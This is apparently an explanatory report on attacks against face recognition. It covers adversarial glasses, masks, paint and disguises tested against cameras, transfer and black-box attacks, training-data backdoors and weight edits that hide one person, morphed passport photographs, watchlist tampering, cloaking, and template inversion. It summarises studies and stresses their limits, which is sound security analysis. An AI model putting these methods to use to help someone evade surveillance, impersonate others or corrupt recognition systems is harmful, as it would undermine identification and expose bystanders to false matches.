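Here *x* is the attacker's image and *f* is the model. The calculation resembles training, in which developers adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss on a fixed set of photographs, except that the attacker adjusts the photograph and keeps the weights fixed.

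A watchlist system compares templates, so the attacker has to move a similarity score across a threshold. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) restates dodging and impersonation in these terms. A dodger lowers the cosine similarity between the new image and their own stored template. An impersonator raises the similarity to the target's template and also has to keep it higher than the similarity to anyone else's, because the system in the study names the person with the highest score.

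Suppose a man scores 0.62 against his own watchlist photograph and 0.05 against that of the person he wants to impersonate. The threshold is 0.40.

| Aim | Score now | Score needed | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 0.62 (own) | 0.40 or less | Down by at least 0.22 |
| Impersonation | 0.05 (target) | Above 0.40 | Up by more than 0.35 |

The difference also shows in the angles between templates. A score of 0.62 corresponds to an angle of about 52°, 0.40 to 66° and 0.05 to 87°. The man has to turn his template by at least 15° to dodge and by at least 21° to impersonate. More importantly, he can dodge by turning it in any of many directions away from his own template, while impersonation requires a turn towards one particular template.

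In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) pasted calculated patches into digital images and tested them on FaceNet. The average similarity to the target rose from 0.18 to 0.48, but the similarity to the attacker's own face only fell from 0.75 to 0.69. On average, the altered images were still closer to the attacker than to the target. The impersonation success rate was 27%.

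Dodging isn't always easier than impersonation. Someone who scores 0.90 against their own photograph and 0.35 against a lookalike's would need a smaller change in score to impersonate the lookalike than to dodge. The difficulty of impersonation also depends on whether the attacker needs to match a particular person. In the laser tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, all 15 attackers could match at least one of 1,000 people in a database. When the researchers picked five targets at random, none of the 15 could match two of them at any setting.

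The threshold affects the two aims in opposite ways. If the operator in the example raises it from 0.40 to 0.50, impersonation requires a rise of more than 0.45, but dodging requires a fall of only 0.12. Police forces that raise their thresholds to avoid false alerts therefore also make dodging easier.

### From an image file to a pair of glasses

Sharif and colleagues began by editing image files. When they could change any pixel on the face, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, and the average change to a pixel was 1.7, probably too small to see. They then measured the error introduced by printing a pattern and scanning it. The error averaged 22.9, more than ten times the average change, so printing would have destroyed changes that small.

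A pattern that somebody wears has to be stronger than one added directly to a digital image, and it has to work despite several distortions. When the wearer turns their head, the pattern changes shape and position in the image. Lighting shifts its colours and adds shadows. A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and a camera blurs sharp differences between neighbouring points. The face detector and the alignment software then crop and rotate the image before the recognition model receives it.

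Researchers look for a single pattern that works across many pictures of the wearer and has gradual transitions between printable colours. These requirements rule out many patterns that would work in a digital image. Glasses are suitable because many people wear them and the frames provide a fixed surface near the eyes. In the 2016 experiment, the frames usually covered about 6% of the image.

### The eyeglass experiment of 2016

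Sharif and colleagues started with a published network already trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They adapted it into two smaller models. One recognised ten people, five from the researchers' laboratory and five celebrities. The other recognised 143 people, 140 celebrities and the three wearers. On ordinary test images, the models were right about 97% of the time.

The wearers were the paper's first three authors: a 41-year-old white man (A), a 24-year-old South Asian woman (B) and a 24-year-old Middle Eastern man (C). Each stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs in each session. Without the glasses, both models identified all three correctly in every picture. The researchers then used full knowledge of each model to calculate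 separate frames for each wearer, model and aim, and printed them for about 22 cents a pair.

| Wearer | People the model knew | Images that dodged | Impersonation target | Images that impersonated | Same, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
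| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

None of wearer C's first set of dodging photographs fooled the ten-person model, and C succeeded only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model associated glasses with C, the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs.

The last column shows the results when the model accepted only identities above a minimum probability, 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger. At 0.85, the smaller model still accepted 92% of the correct identifications and accepted no impostors in a zero-effort test, in which nobody tries to fool the model. Yet when A and B did try, 48% of A's photographs and 75% of B's passed as the target, so the zero-effort result gave no assurance against deliberate impersonation.

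The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internal workings they couldn't see. They gave it training photographs of the same ten people. For each submitted image, the service returned the three most likely names with confidence scores, which the researchers used to improve the next attempt. They chose four pairs of attacker and target and ran each attack three times. All the attacks succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The researchers tested this only digitally, by editing the glasses into photographs.

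The experiment showed that an adversarial pattern printed on an accessory could still work when photographed by a real camera. Its success rates don't estimate how often a stranger would evade face recognition from a police van, because they come from three people, and photographs from one session are so alike that 40 successes are closer to one successful trial than to 40 independent ones. Each model also had to choose from a short list of names. In the digital tests with glasses, impersonation succeeded every time against the two small models but 92% of the time against the original network, which covered 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues think the rate was lower because other identities sometimes lay between the attacker and the target.

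Evasion would be harder in a moving crowd. The 97% for wearer B means the model still recognised about one photograph in 36, and a street camera takes many frames of each passer-by, so a single recognisable frame may be enough for an alert. Sharif and colleagues considered their conditions realistic for some indoor uses, such as access to a building, and left changing light and distance on the street for later work. They also didn't ask observers whether the glasses looked suspicious.

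### Near-infrared cameras

Some systems use near-infrared light, which lets a camera capture a face in the dark. Their images vary less with the surrounding light and contain no colour, which could make them harder to manipulate. Cohen and Sharif tested this in a dark room with three new wearers, six models and printed glasses. They took ten photographs for each combination of wearer, model and aim. On average, dodging succeeded in 98% of the photographs and impersonation in 78%.

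One of the six models had received extra training against attacks of this kind. The success rate for impersonation fell to 37% against this model, but dodging still succeeded in 97% of the photographs. The test reproduced the main result of the 2016 study with different people, cameras and models, although one researcher took part in both studies and each study was run in a single room.

### Attacks without access to the model

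Both experiments with printed glasses were white-box attacks, but an attacker on the street would normally have to make a black-box attack. One way is to send images to the system and learn from its answers, as in the Face++ test. Kaznacheev and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries to calculate their forehead patch, and each answer contained an exact similarity score. A passer-by can't make that many queries by walking past a police van.

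The other way is to calculate the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, which researchers call transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues describe cases where many different models misjudged the same altered image. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one model also reverses them in the others.

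Attacks transfer unevenly between face recognition models. Cohen and Sharif tested each wearer's printed glasses on models other than the one used to calculate the pattern. Among three closely related models, dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of the photographs and impersonation in 0% to 37%. Impersonation never transferred to or from a fourth model with a different design, and dodging succeeded in 0% to 13% of the photographs, with one exception at 33%. Attacks also transferred less often when the pattern was worn. Between one pair of models, dodging succeeded in 99% of the digital tests and 63% of the physical ones.

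Other results depend on whether the attacker wants to avoid a match or resemble a chosen target. *SIDeR* (2026) reports that most existing methods transfer poorly to FaceNet, because its templates capture different features from those of ArcFace and similar models. Kaznacheev and colleagues, however, had more success on FaceNet than on ArcFace, probably because they only wanted to avoid a match and FaceNet loses many matches when anything unusual covers the forehead. The commercial tests in *SIDeR* measured similarity to a chosen target, which covering the forehead does not increase.

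An attacker who obtained a police force's recognition model may still need to know, or allow for, the rest of its software. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, kept the same ArcFace model and changed only the face detector that runs before it. Each detector crops the face a little differently, which shifts and rescales the attacker's pattern. In the worst case for the attacker, digital attacks that had always succeeded with the matching detector succeeded only 22% of the time with another.

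Success rates for impersonation also need a baseline. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which tests impersonation with substitute models, reports that unaltered photographs matched the target in about 4% of cases on average, and in almost 14% for one model and set of photographs. A 20% success rate in that case would be much weaker evidence that the alteration works than the same rate in a system that almost never confuses two people.

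Attackers can avoid some of this uncertainty by buying access to the product they want to fool. Many operators of face recognition services publicly state that they use a commercial system such as Amazon Rekognition. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who use paid access to the same system to choose master faces, images that each match unusually many people. Within 5 to 30 login attempts, these attackers impersonated users more often than ordinary impostors did. The attack relies on repeated attempts, which a login screen allows but a street camera doesn't.

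### Painted faces and current models

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces how researchers since 2016 have moved calculated patterns from glasses to stickers, fabric masks and makeup. Many of these patterns still require a printer or a separate calculation for each wearer. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for simple stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on their face and that would work against many models.

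The researchers first tested the patterns on digital faces. They used an image generator to add the paint to photographs, then tested ten recognition models on whether two pictures showed the same person. With the strongest pattern, average accuracy fell to 26%. The researchers then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint. On real faces, the pattern that had been strongest in the digital test reduced average accuracy only from 99.5% to 80%. A random pattern reduced it to 95%, so calculating the pattern did make it more effective.

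Accuracy varied widely around the average. It fell to 55% and 49% on the two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on all three transformers, a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. A large convolutional network, an older type, also remained at 95%. Newer and larger models therefore resisted this pattern better. Borsukiewicz and colleagues deliberately used the same few patterns for everyone, so their results don't show whether these models would resist glasses calculated for one wearer and one known model, like those of 2016.

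The photographs also made matching easier, because the lighting was good and the unpainted pictures used for comparison were taken the same day. The paint moved the similarity scores well towards the threshold, but often not past it. Several volunteers said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use a stricter threshold, which would turn the same drop in similarity into a failed match, but they could not check this because they had no access to the phones' scores.

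## How well evasion works outside the laboratory

The volunteers who tested printed glasses and face paint posed for the camera, and the researchers scored one picture at a time. A station camera records people as they walk, often from above and in uneven light, and may capture dozens of frames of each person. A disguise therefore has to work for longer and from more angles, but recognition also fails more often in these conditions.

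### Frames, paths and cameras

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews attacks on software that detects people and follows them through video. It does not cover face recognition, but its main argument applies there. An attack that succeeds in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity from other frames.

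Tracking software makes this recovery possible by joining the boxes around a person in successive frames into a single path. Suppose a wanted man's glasses fool the recognition model in 29 frames out of 30. If the model recognises him in the remaining frame, the system can attach his name to the whole path. A second camera further along the platform adds more frames, from another angle and in different light.

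Attackers can also target the tracker. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that make it swap two people's identities. In a face recognition system, such a swap could attach a wanted person's name to a bystander whose face never matched.

Distance weakens a calculated pattern because the camera records less of its detail. If a face 15 cm wide covers 50 pixels, each pixel averages an area 3 mm across, and anything finer disappears. But the face loses detail too, so a distant camera is not necessarily harder to evade.

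Some systems combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which record heat. A printed pattern may not show up in a thermal image, so a test with ordinary cameras is a poor guide to how a combined system will perform. Researchers have therefore built attacks from heated bulbs, infrared patches and clothing that takes effect only when the wearer heats it. A guard who saw the system work normally before then would learn little about how it will perform once the clothing is heated.

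### Seven disguises and three camera positions

Petrelli and colleagues ran one of the few trials in which disguised people walked past cameras in different positions. First, six product designers spent two hours imagining ways to avoid recognition, without discussing what the software could do, and produced 120 ideas. The researchers merged similar ideas and kept 50, most of them as quick mock-ups that they tried on themselves. Nineteen beat every combination of model and camera in these laboratory tests. The successful ideas hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks and false facial parts that left this area visible failed.

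The researchers turned the 19 ideas into seven disguises. Three were snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face and printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The fourth was a pair of dusty safety goggles, added after a researcher's phone would not unlock while they were wearing them. The other three used lights: glasses that shone at the camera, a straw hat that lit the face from its brim, and a cap that threw moving colours onto the face. For comfort and safety, the researchers replaced some of the stronger lights and patterns from the laboratory tests with milder ones. They later called this a mistake, because the lights worked less well than expected.

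In the first trial, 14 white participants walked past three cameras in the disguises. One camera was in the upper corner of a hall, one pointed down from above a corridor door, and one faced the participants directly, as at a passport gate. On the third camera, two open-source models, FaceNet-512 and VGG-Face, identified everyone without a disguise. In the hall and the corridor, VGG-Face identified no more than 70% of undisguised participants. FaceNet-512 did better on them, but in the hall it fell to 70% or below for every disguise except the straw hat with its lights off.

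The corridor had sharp changes of light, and the hall camera pointed down at a steep angle. Recognition can fail under such conditions even without a disguise, so a disguise's success rate is informative only when compared with how often recognition fails for bare faces at the same camera.

The second trial took place only at the gate, where recognition worked best. Of the 39 participants, 22 were white, nine came from India and eight from Nigeria. The software took two frames per second from each video, compared them with one good photograph of every participant and chose the name that came up most often. The researchers tried 54 combinations of face detector, recognition model and distance measure.

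Even here, recognition sometimes failed without a disguise. The most consistent combination identified 36 of the 39 people. The best combination that used ArcFace missed five of the 22 white participants. The three people the software missed most often had all paused in front of the camera for a few seconds, so haste did not explain the failures.

The table shows the share of white participants, the largest group, whom the software identified correctly. The 2024 tests used the same videos with newer models. For the last two columns, the researchers used one of these models, QMagFace, with a single setting, and then added photographs of 3,000 strangers to the database.

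| Disguise | 2023, best combination | 2024, best combination | QMagFace, 39 people | QMagFace, 3,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Dusty goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Straw hat, lights on | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Cap, lights on | 68% | 76% | 57% | 65% |
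| Glasses, lights on | 59% | 73% | 55% | 57% |

The first two columns favor the software because they show the result for whichever combination did best against each disguise. An operator has to choose one combination without knowing what people will wear.

Newer models identified people wearing the snoods far more often. The lined snood, the most effective disguise in 2023, lost most of its effect within about a year. It regained that effect when the database grew, though the bigger database hardly affected the identification of bare faces. A glimpse of a face can be enough to pick someone out of 39 people but not out of 3,000, and a police watchlist is usually larger still. With the bigger database, the model identified only one of the nine Indian participants and one of the eight Nigerian participants when they wore the goggles.

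The lit straw hat had a stronger effect on white participants than on the others. Petrelli and colleagues write that the light made black participants easier to recognise, but their best recognition result for this group fell from seven people out of eight with the lights off to six with them on. The groups were too small to settle the question.

Disguises also led the software to name the wrong person. Across the combinations tested in 2023, it mistook white participants without a disguise for one bearded Indian man 55 times. With disguises, it made the same mistake about 950 times, an average of about 95 for each of the ten disguise conditions (the three electronic disguises count twice, with lights on and off). Someone who only wants to avoid recognition can therefore cause a stranger to be falsely matched, although a strict threshold would turn many of these errors into non-matches.

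These results do not show how often the disguises would work against a commercial police product. The researchers had promised participants that the videos would stay on their own computers, so they used only open-source software, which they expected to perform worse than commercial products. They also used a high-quality streaming camera instead of a surveillance camera, and participants walked towards it alone.

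### Calculated patterns in motion

During the pandemic, when a face mask aroused no suspicion, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) measured how much better a mask with a computed pattern evades face recognition than a plain one when the wearer is walking. For *Adversarial Mask*, they computed a single pattern intended to work for any wearer and printed it on fabric and paper masks. Thirty people each walked down a long corridor towards a network camera seven times, once with a bare face and once in each of six masks.

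The system recognised people with bare faces in 75% of the frames in which it found a face. An ordinary blue mask lowered this rate to 53%, and a mask of random colours lowered it to 55%. Masks printed with the lower half of another person's face lowered the rate to about 30%. A fabric mask with the calculated pattern lowered it to 5.7%. All the masks covered the same part of the face, so most of the difference between 55% and 5.7% came from the calculation.

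The system counted a person as identified only if it recognised them in seven frames out of ten. It identified one of the 30 people when they wore the fabric mask with the calculated pattern, and at least 25 of the 30 in every condition without the pattern.

A different rule could have changed the result. If a model recognises a person in a share *p* of frames, and each frame is an independent chance, the probability of at least one recognition in *n* frames is:

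1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5.7% and 50 frames, the chance of at least one match is about 95%. A system that sent an alert after a single match might therefore have caught most of the people the seven-in-ten rule missed.

The true figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and tend to succeed or fail together. The matches for masks with another person's face must have come in runs. If frames were independent, a recognition rate of 30% would produce seven matches in a given set of ten only about 1% of the time, yet the system identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers. Alerting on a single frame also causes more false alerts, because every stranger gets more chances to match by accident. Zolfi and colleagues chose their rule to avoid such alerts.

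The main test was a white-box attack on ArcFace, the model the researchers had used to calculate the pattern. When they ran the recorded faces through other models, the masks had a similar effect, but these models all used the same family of networks. The system's threshold was also loose, with a false match rate of 1%, far higher than in the police settings described earlier. A stricter threshold would have made the masks more effective.

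Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, attacked an earlier step, face detection. They used three public face detectors to compute black-and-white patches, which they printed and stuck to the cheeks of 17 participants. Unlike random patches, these hid faces from detectors that the researchers had not used to compute them. At 60 cm from a laptop camera, the success rate reached 97.5%.

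The researchers also counted frames in short videos of a person who moved their head and changed expression:

| Patches and distance | Frames | Frames with a detected face |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Calculated patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| Calculated patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 | 647 (100%) |

The detector found the face more often as the distance grew. In a street system, each of the 19 frames at 90 cm would have given the recognition model an image to compare with the watchlist, though the patches might still have prevented a match.

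Ma and colleagues report that the patches also worked against a commercial surveillance camera, of a type that buildings installed during the pandemic to check visitors' temperatures. But they measured success rates only at distances up to 90 cm, and they warn that the patches could fail at long distances, in blurred images or in poor light. The patches were 5 cm wide and 6 cm high, so an officer standing nearby would probably notice them. Narrower patches quickly lost their effect.

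The 2026 face-paint study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues used still photographs, so it cannot show how well paint works while the wearer is walking. The gap between calculated and random paint was much smaller than that between the calculated and random masks of 2021, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to newer models alone.

In the paint study, the computer simulation greatly exaggerated the paint's effect, but it ranked the patterns in roughly the right order, so it helped the researchers choose one.

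### noRecognition and clothing against cameras

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, presented noRecognition, a project that creates patterns to hide people and vehicles from detection software. Its program generates a pattern, tests it and changes it if the detection software still finds the object. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the project ran about 31 million tests and produced patterns that beat all 11 open-source detection algorithms Swearingen tried.

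A different pattern may have beaten each algorithm. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying that beating one model is a solved problem and that the search is now for a pattern that works across many. According to the article, the millions of tests were digital. Given the results with face paint, such tests are better evidence of which pattern is strongest than of how well it will work on a street.

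For the first public test, Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, the number-plate reader discussed earlier. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective. The demonstration used only one car and was reported by the project's founder, so it provides no success rate for other cars, cameras or distances.

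The result also does not show that the patterns defeat face recognition. A vehicle detector looks for a car, a person detector for a human figure and a face detector for a face. A patterned sweatshirt that hides its wearer from a person detector leaves the face uncovered. The police system described earlier searches the frame for faces without first detecting people, so it can still compare the wearer's face with the watchlist. The sweatshirt could prevent a match only if the software looked for faces solely inside boxes drawn by a person detector. The project also sells a fabric tube that can cover the lower face, but such a covering may work because it hides part of the face, whatever is printed on it.

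Buyers have few ways to check such products. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the project's website so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This may protect the patterns, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to test. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. Schneier argues that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even tested clothing may stop working when the software changes. The lined snood supports the second point, since it hid most of its wearers from older models but only about a quarter of them from newer ones.

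### Cheap methods and real attackers

A calculated pattern is worth using only if nothing simpler works as well. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument about adversarial examples in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), and Apruzzese and colleagues developed it in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Attackers use gradients to work out how to change each pixel. According to this view, someone trying to fool a system will usually choose the easiest method available, and researchers who study only subtle calculated changes may overlook the attacks that matter most.

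*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry professionals, who considered visible but easy attacks more dangerous to commercial products than sophisticated, invisible ones. Some said that simple attacks had already threatened their products. The paper's example attack, which used a printed photograph of the victim and a coloured light bulb, passed both the check for a live face and the match to the victim in 88% of attempts. These findings apply more to entrances than to streets, however, because an attacker at an unattended door has time to hold up a photograph, while doing so in front of a police van would look odd.

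On a street, the easy methods are to cover the face, look down or take another route. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint, which took five to ten minutes to apply. The dusty goggles needed no calculation. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that opponents of number-plate cameras have tried physical barriers as well as computer-generated patterns.

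The argument is weaker where a covered face attracts attention. A person who has to look ordinary to a guard but unfamiliar to the software is better served by a subtle pattern than by a scarf. The calculated masks had this advantage in 2021, when nearly everyone wore a mask, but they would stand out more in a crowd of bare faces.

An expert can calculate a pattern and sell it to people who know nothing about neural networks. The project noRecognition plans 50 copies of each garment, each copy with a pattern generated for a single person. Its crowdfunding campaign asked for $5,000 and raised more than $40,000. The buyers appear to want privacy, but an offender could order a sweatshirt too. The effort of calculating a pattern is therefore less of an obstacle to attackers once somebody sells finished ones.

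None of these trials shows what offenders do, because the people in them were volunteers or researchers. Even if successful evasion were common on the street, there would be little public record of it. Deployment logs leave out missed matches, and an arrest log looks the same whether someone on the watchlist evaded the system or was never there. An investigator might discover a case later by checking whether an arrested suspect had previously walked past a camera in disguise. That check may be impossible where the police delete images that produced no match, as they did in Croydon.

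## Poisoned data, stolen templates and hijacked cameras

A person who evades a street camera changes only the image it captures. Other attackers change the system itself or steal data from it, and most of them need more access than a passer-by has. They can attack as early as the model's training, perhaps years before a police force buys it.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting the data or the model before or during training. The training method described earlier moves templates closer together when their photographs have the same name and further apart when the names differ, but the training program can't check whether the names are right. If someone files half of a woman's photographs under an invented name, training pushes her templates apart, and the model may fail to match her.

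A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, to some training photographs and labels them with the name of the person they want to impersonate. The model learns to associate the sunglasses with that name because doing so reduces its training error. The trigger can be subtle. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives an example in which photographs of James Bond wearing light makeup are labelled as Donald Trump, so the model learns to treat the makeup as a sign of Trump.

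*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports an experiment on a face recognition model trained to identify 500 people from ten photographs of each. The model named everyone correctly in ordinary tests. A simple backdoor attack succeeded 83% of the time. The researchers then tried two standard ways of cleaning the model. Continued training on clean photographs cut the success rate to 3%. Fine-pruning, which removes units that clean photographs hardly activate and then retrains the rest, cut it to 11%.

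These defences may be less effective in practice than they appeared. The paper attributes their success to the small number of photographs per person, which made the network quick to forget what it had learned. It also proposes helping backdoors survive by tying them to the parts of the network that make ordinary decisions. And a police force that buys a sealed product can't retrain it.

The experiment also used a fixed list of names, whereas people on a police watchlist are usually not in the training photographs, so a backdoor for a watchlist system has to distort the templates. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes one such backdoor, called a master key, which its inventors planted in the part of the network that computes templates.

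Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger occurs by chance in one photograph in 100,000, a test with 5,000 photographs has about a 5% chance of including it, and the resulting mistake would look like any other. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), Raj, Pal and Arora searched for triggers directly. Given a compromised network, their method listed five candidates, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among them 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. A buyer who already knew that a network was compromised would still miss about a quarter of the triggers with the better method.

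Attackers can also poison the software that protects a face recognition system. Many systems that unlock phones or doors first check whether a live face or a photograph is in front of the camera. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor in this check that could let a fake face through to the recognition model.

### A model altered by its supplier

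An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need to alter its training data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) reports that simple changes to a network's weights can make it err only on specific people.

A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that every template is an arrow of length 1, and that all templates of one wanted man have a component of 0.8 in a particular direction. The rest of each template varies from picture to picture and on average adds nothing to the similarity. Two photographs of him then score about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If somebody edits the last step of the network to delete this direction, his score falls to about 0. Another person's templates might have a component of only 0.05 in that direction, so deleting it would change their scores by about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

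The man could then leave his face uncovered as he walked past any camera that runs the model. A test on thousands of other people would show no loss of accuracy. Comparing the installed file with the supplier's original would expose a change made after delivery, but not one made earlier at the supplier.

How realistic such attacks are depends on who the attacker is. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* considers backdoors that require changes to the training data far from feasible, because attackers often don't know which system they face and can't alter the data used to train a model that someone else has already built. This is a good argument about outsiders, but it doesn't cover employees, contractors or the third-party training services that *From Detection to Correction* identifies as a route for attack.

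Many people can have such access. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes how Flock, the number-plate camera company, used workers in the Philippines, hired through the freelance site Upwork, to review and classify footage of people and vehicles. The article doesn't describe any poisoning, but a dishonest worker could mislabel images. A supplier that has several people label each image would probably catch most of the wrong labels.

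### Morphed photographs and false watchlist entries

A morph is a blend of two people's faces that a system may match to both. In the classic attack, one person applies for a passport with the blended photograph, and an accomplice who resembles it closely enough travels on the passport. The attacker only needs to be able to supply the photograph, which many countries let every applicant do.

The template arithmetic explains why a blend can work. In the earlier example, a man scored 0.62 against his own stored photograph and 0.05 against somebody else's. Suppose that the two stored templates also score 0.05 against each other, and that a morph's template lies exactly halfway between them. The man's score against the morph is then:

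(0.62 + 0.05) / √(2 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.67 / 1.45 = 0.46

By the same calculation, the other person would also score about 0.46, so both would pass a threshold of 0.40 but not one of 0.50. Real morphs blend pixels, so their templates may not fall exactly halfway between those of the two people. Attackers can also improve their chances by choosing two people who look alike.

Morphing has practical limits. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* notes that each morph requires images of the attacker's own face, so other attackers can't use it, and that researchers often optimise morphs as image files without trying to pass a check for a live face. Attackers also have fewer chances to submit a morph to a police watchlist than to a passport office when officers take the custody photographs themselves. A morphed passport photograph could still mislead investigators in a retrospective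 search, because a picture of the accomplice might lead them to the applicant's name.

An attacker who can write to the watchlist has simpler options. Deleting a wanted woman's entry stops alerts for her at every camera, so she doesn't need a disguise. Replacing her photograph with a stranger's also stops those alerts, and it makes the system report the stranger under her name. An officer who carefully compares the street image with the watchlist image will confirm the match, because both show the stranger. To find the error, the officer would have to check the watchlist photograph against the original custody record.

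Making these changes deliberately requires a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a flaw in the database software. But a clerk can also attach the wrong photograph by accident, so a bad entry alone doesn't prove an attack.

### Why cloaked photographs stopped working

Some people have tried to poison face recognition to protect themselves. Cloaking software slightly alters a person's photographs before the person posts them online. If a company collects the photographs and trains a model on them, the model learns a false link between the person's name and the altered features. An ordinary picture of the same face should then fail to match. One such program, Fawkes, had more than 500,000 downloads.

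*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar program called LowKey. It concluded that cloaking gives a false sense of security because once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't alter that copy, but the company can train new models on it for years. The cloak therefore has to fool every later model, including models trained specifically to resist it and models based on methods invented after the user posted the picture.

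Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that the company could defeat cloaking without knowing about it, by waiting for better computer vision models and then applying them to the old photographs.

If a cloak has an 80% chance of fooling each new model, independently of the others, the chance that it fools five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chances would not be independent, but the protection can still only decline with each new model, because the company needs only one that recognizes the person. People can replace patterned glasses that stop working, but they can't update the cloak on a photograph that somebody has already copied.

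Cloaking may still delay recognition, which could help a person who is in danger for a few months. It does not protect against a watchlist built from custody photographs, because the police take those photographs themselves and do not cloak them.

### Turning a template back into a face

Once a system is running, attackers can target its stored templates. Many operators treat these as anonymous because each is a list of several hundred numbers, not a recognizable face. *DiffMI* (2025) reports that operators often store templates unencrypted and that many commercial services expose templates or similarity scores through their programming interfaces.

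Template inversion reconstructs a usable face image from a template. An attacker who has the same recognition model can run many photographs through it, then use the resulting pairs of photographs and templates to train a second network that turns templates back into photographs. Modern attacks add a network that already generates realistic faces, so the attacker only has to find a generated face that produces a template matching the original.

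Early reconstructions tended to look blurred around the eyes, nose and mouth. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combined the stolen template with descriptions of facial features from CLIP, a model trained to relate images to text, and passed the result to a face generator. The resulting faces had sharper features than those from earlier methods, matched the right person more often, and were better at fooling recognition models other than the one that produced the template.

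An attacker may not need to steal a template if a service reveals exact similarity scores, because they can calculate it from its scores against enough known templates. For example, suppose a template has two numbers and length 1, and the attacker knows that it scores 0.6 against (1, 0) and 0.8 against (0, 1). The template must be (0.6, 0.8). A template of 512 numbers requires 512 suitable scores if the scores are exact, and more if the service rounds them. An online service may return that many scores to a paying customer, but people walking past a police van don't receive any.

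Success rates for inversion depend heavily on what counts as success. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a reconstruction as successful if a recognition model other than the one attacked matches it to the target. The second model matters because an image calculated from one model's templates could be an adversarial example that fools that model without resembling the person.

The paper sets its threshold for ArcFace at a similarity of 0.105, where false matches and missed matches are about equally common. Two templates with that score are 84° apart. A watchlist search has to reject thousands of strangers for every passer-by, so it needs a much stricter threshold, and many reconstructions that pass at 0.105 could fail it. The success rate at 0.105 therefore overstates the danger of an alert under a false name. That rate is more relevant to the loss of anonymity, because even an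 imperfect portrait can help somebody find the person it shows.

### Why a face can't be reissued

A leaked password becomes worthless once the user changes it. But a stolen face template stays useful even if the user enrolls a new photograph with the same model, because the model was trained to produce similar templates from different photographs of the same face.

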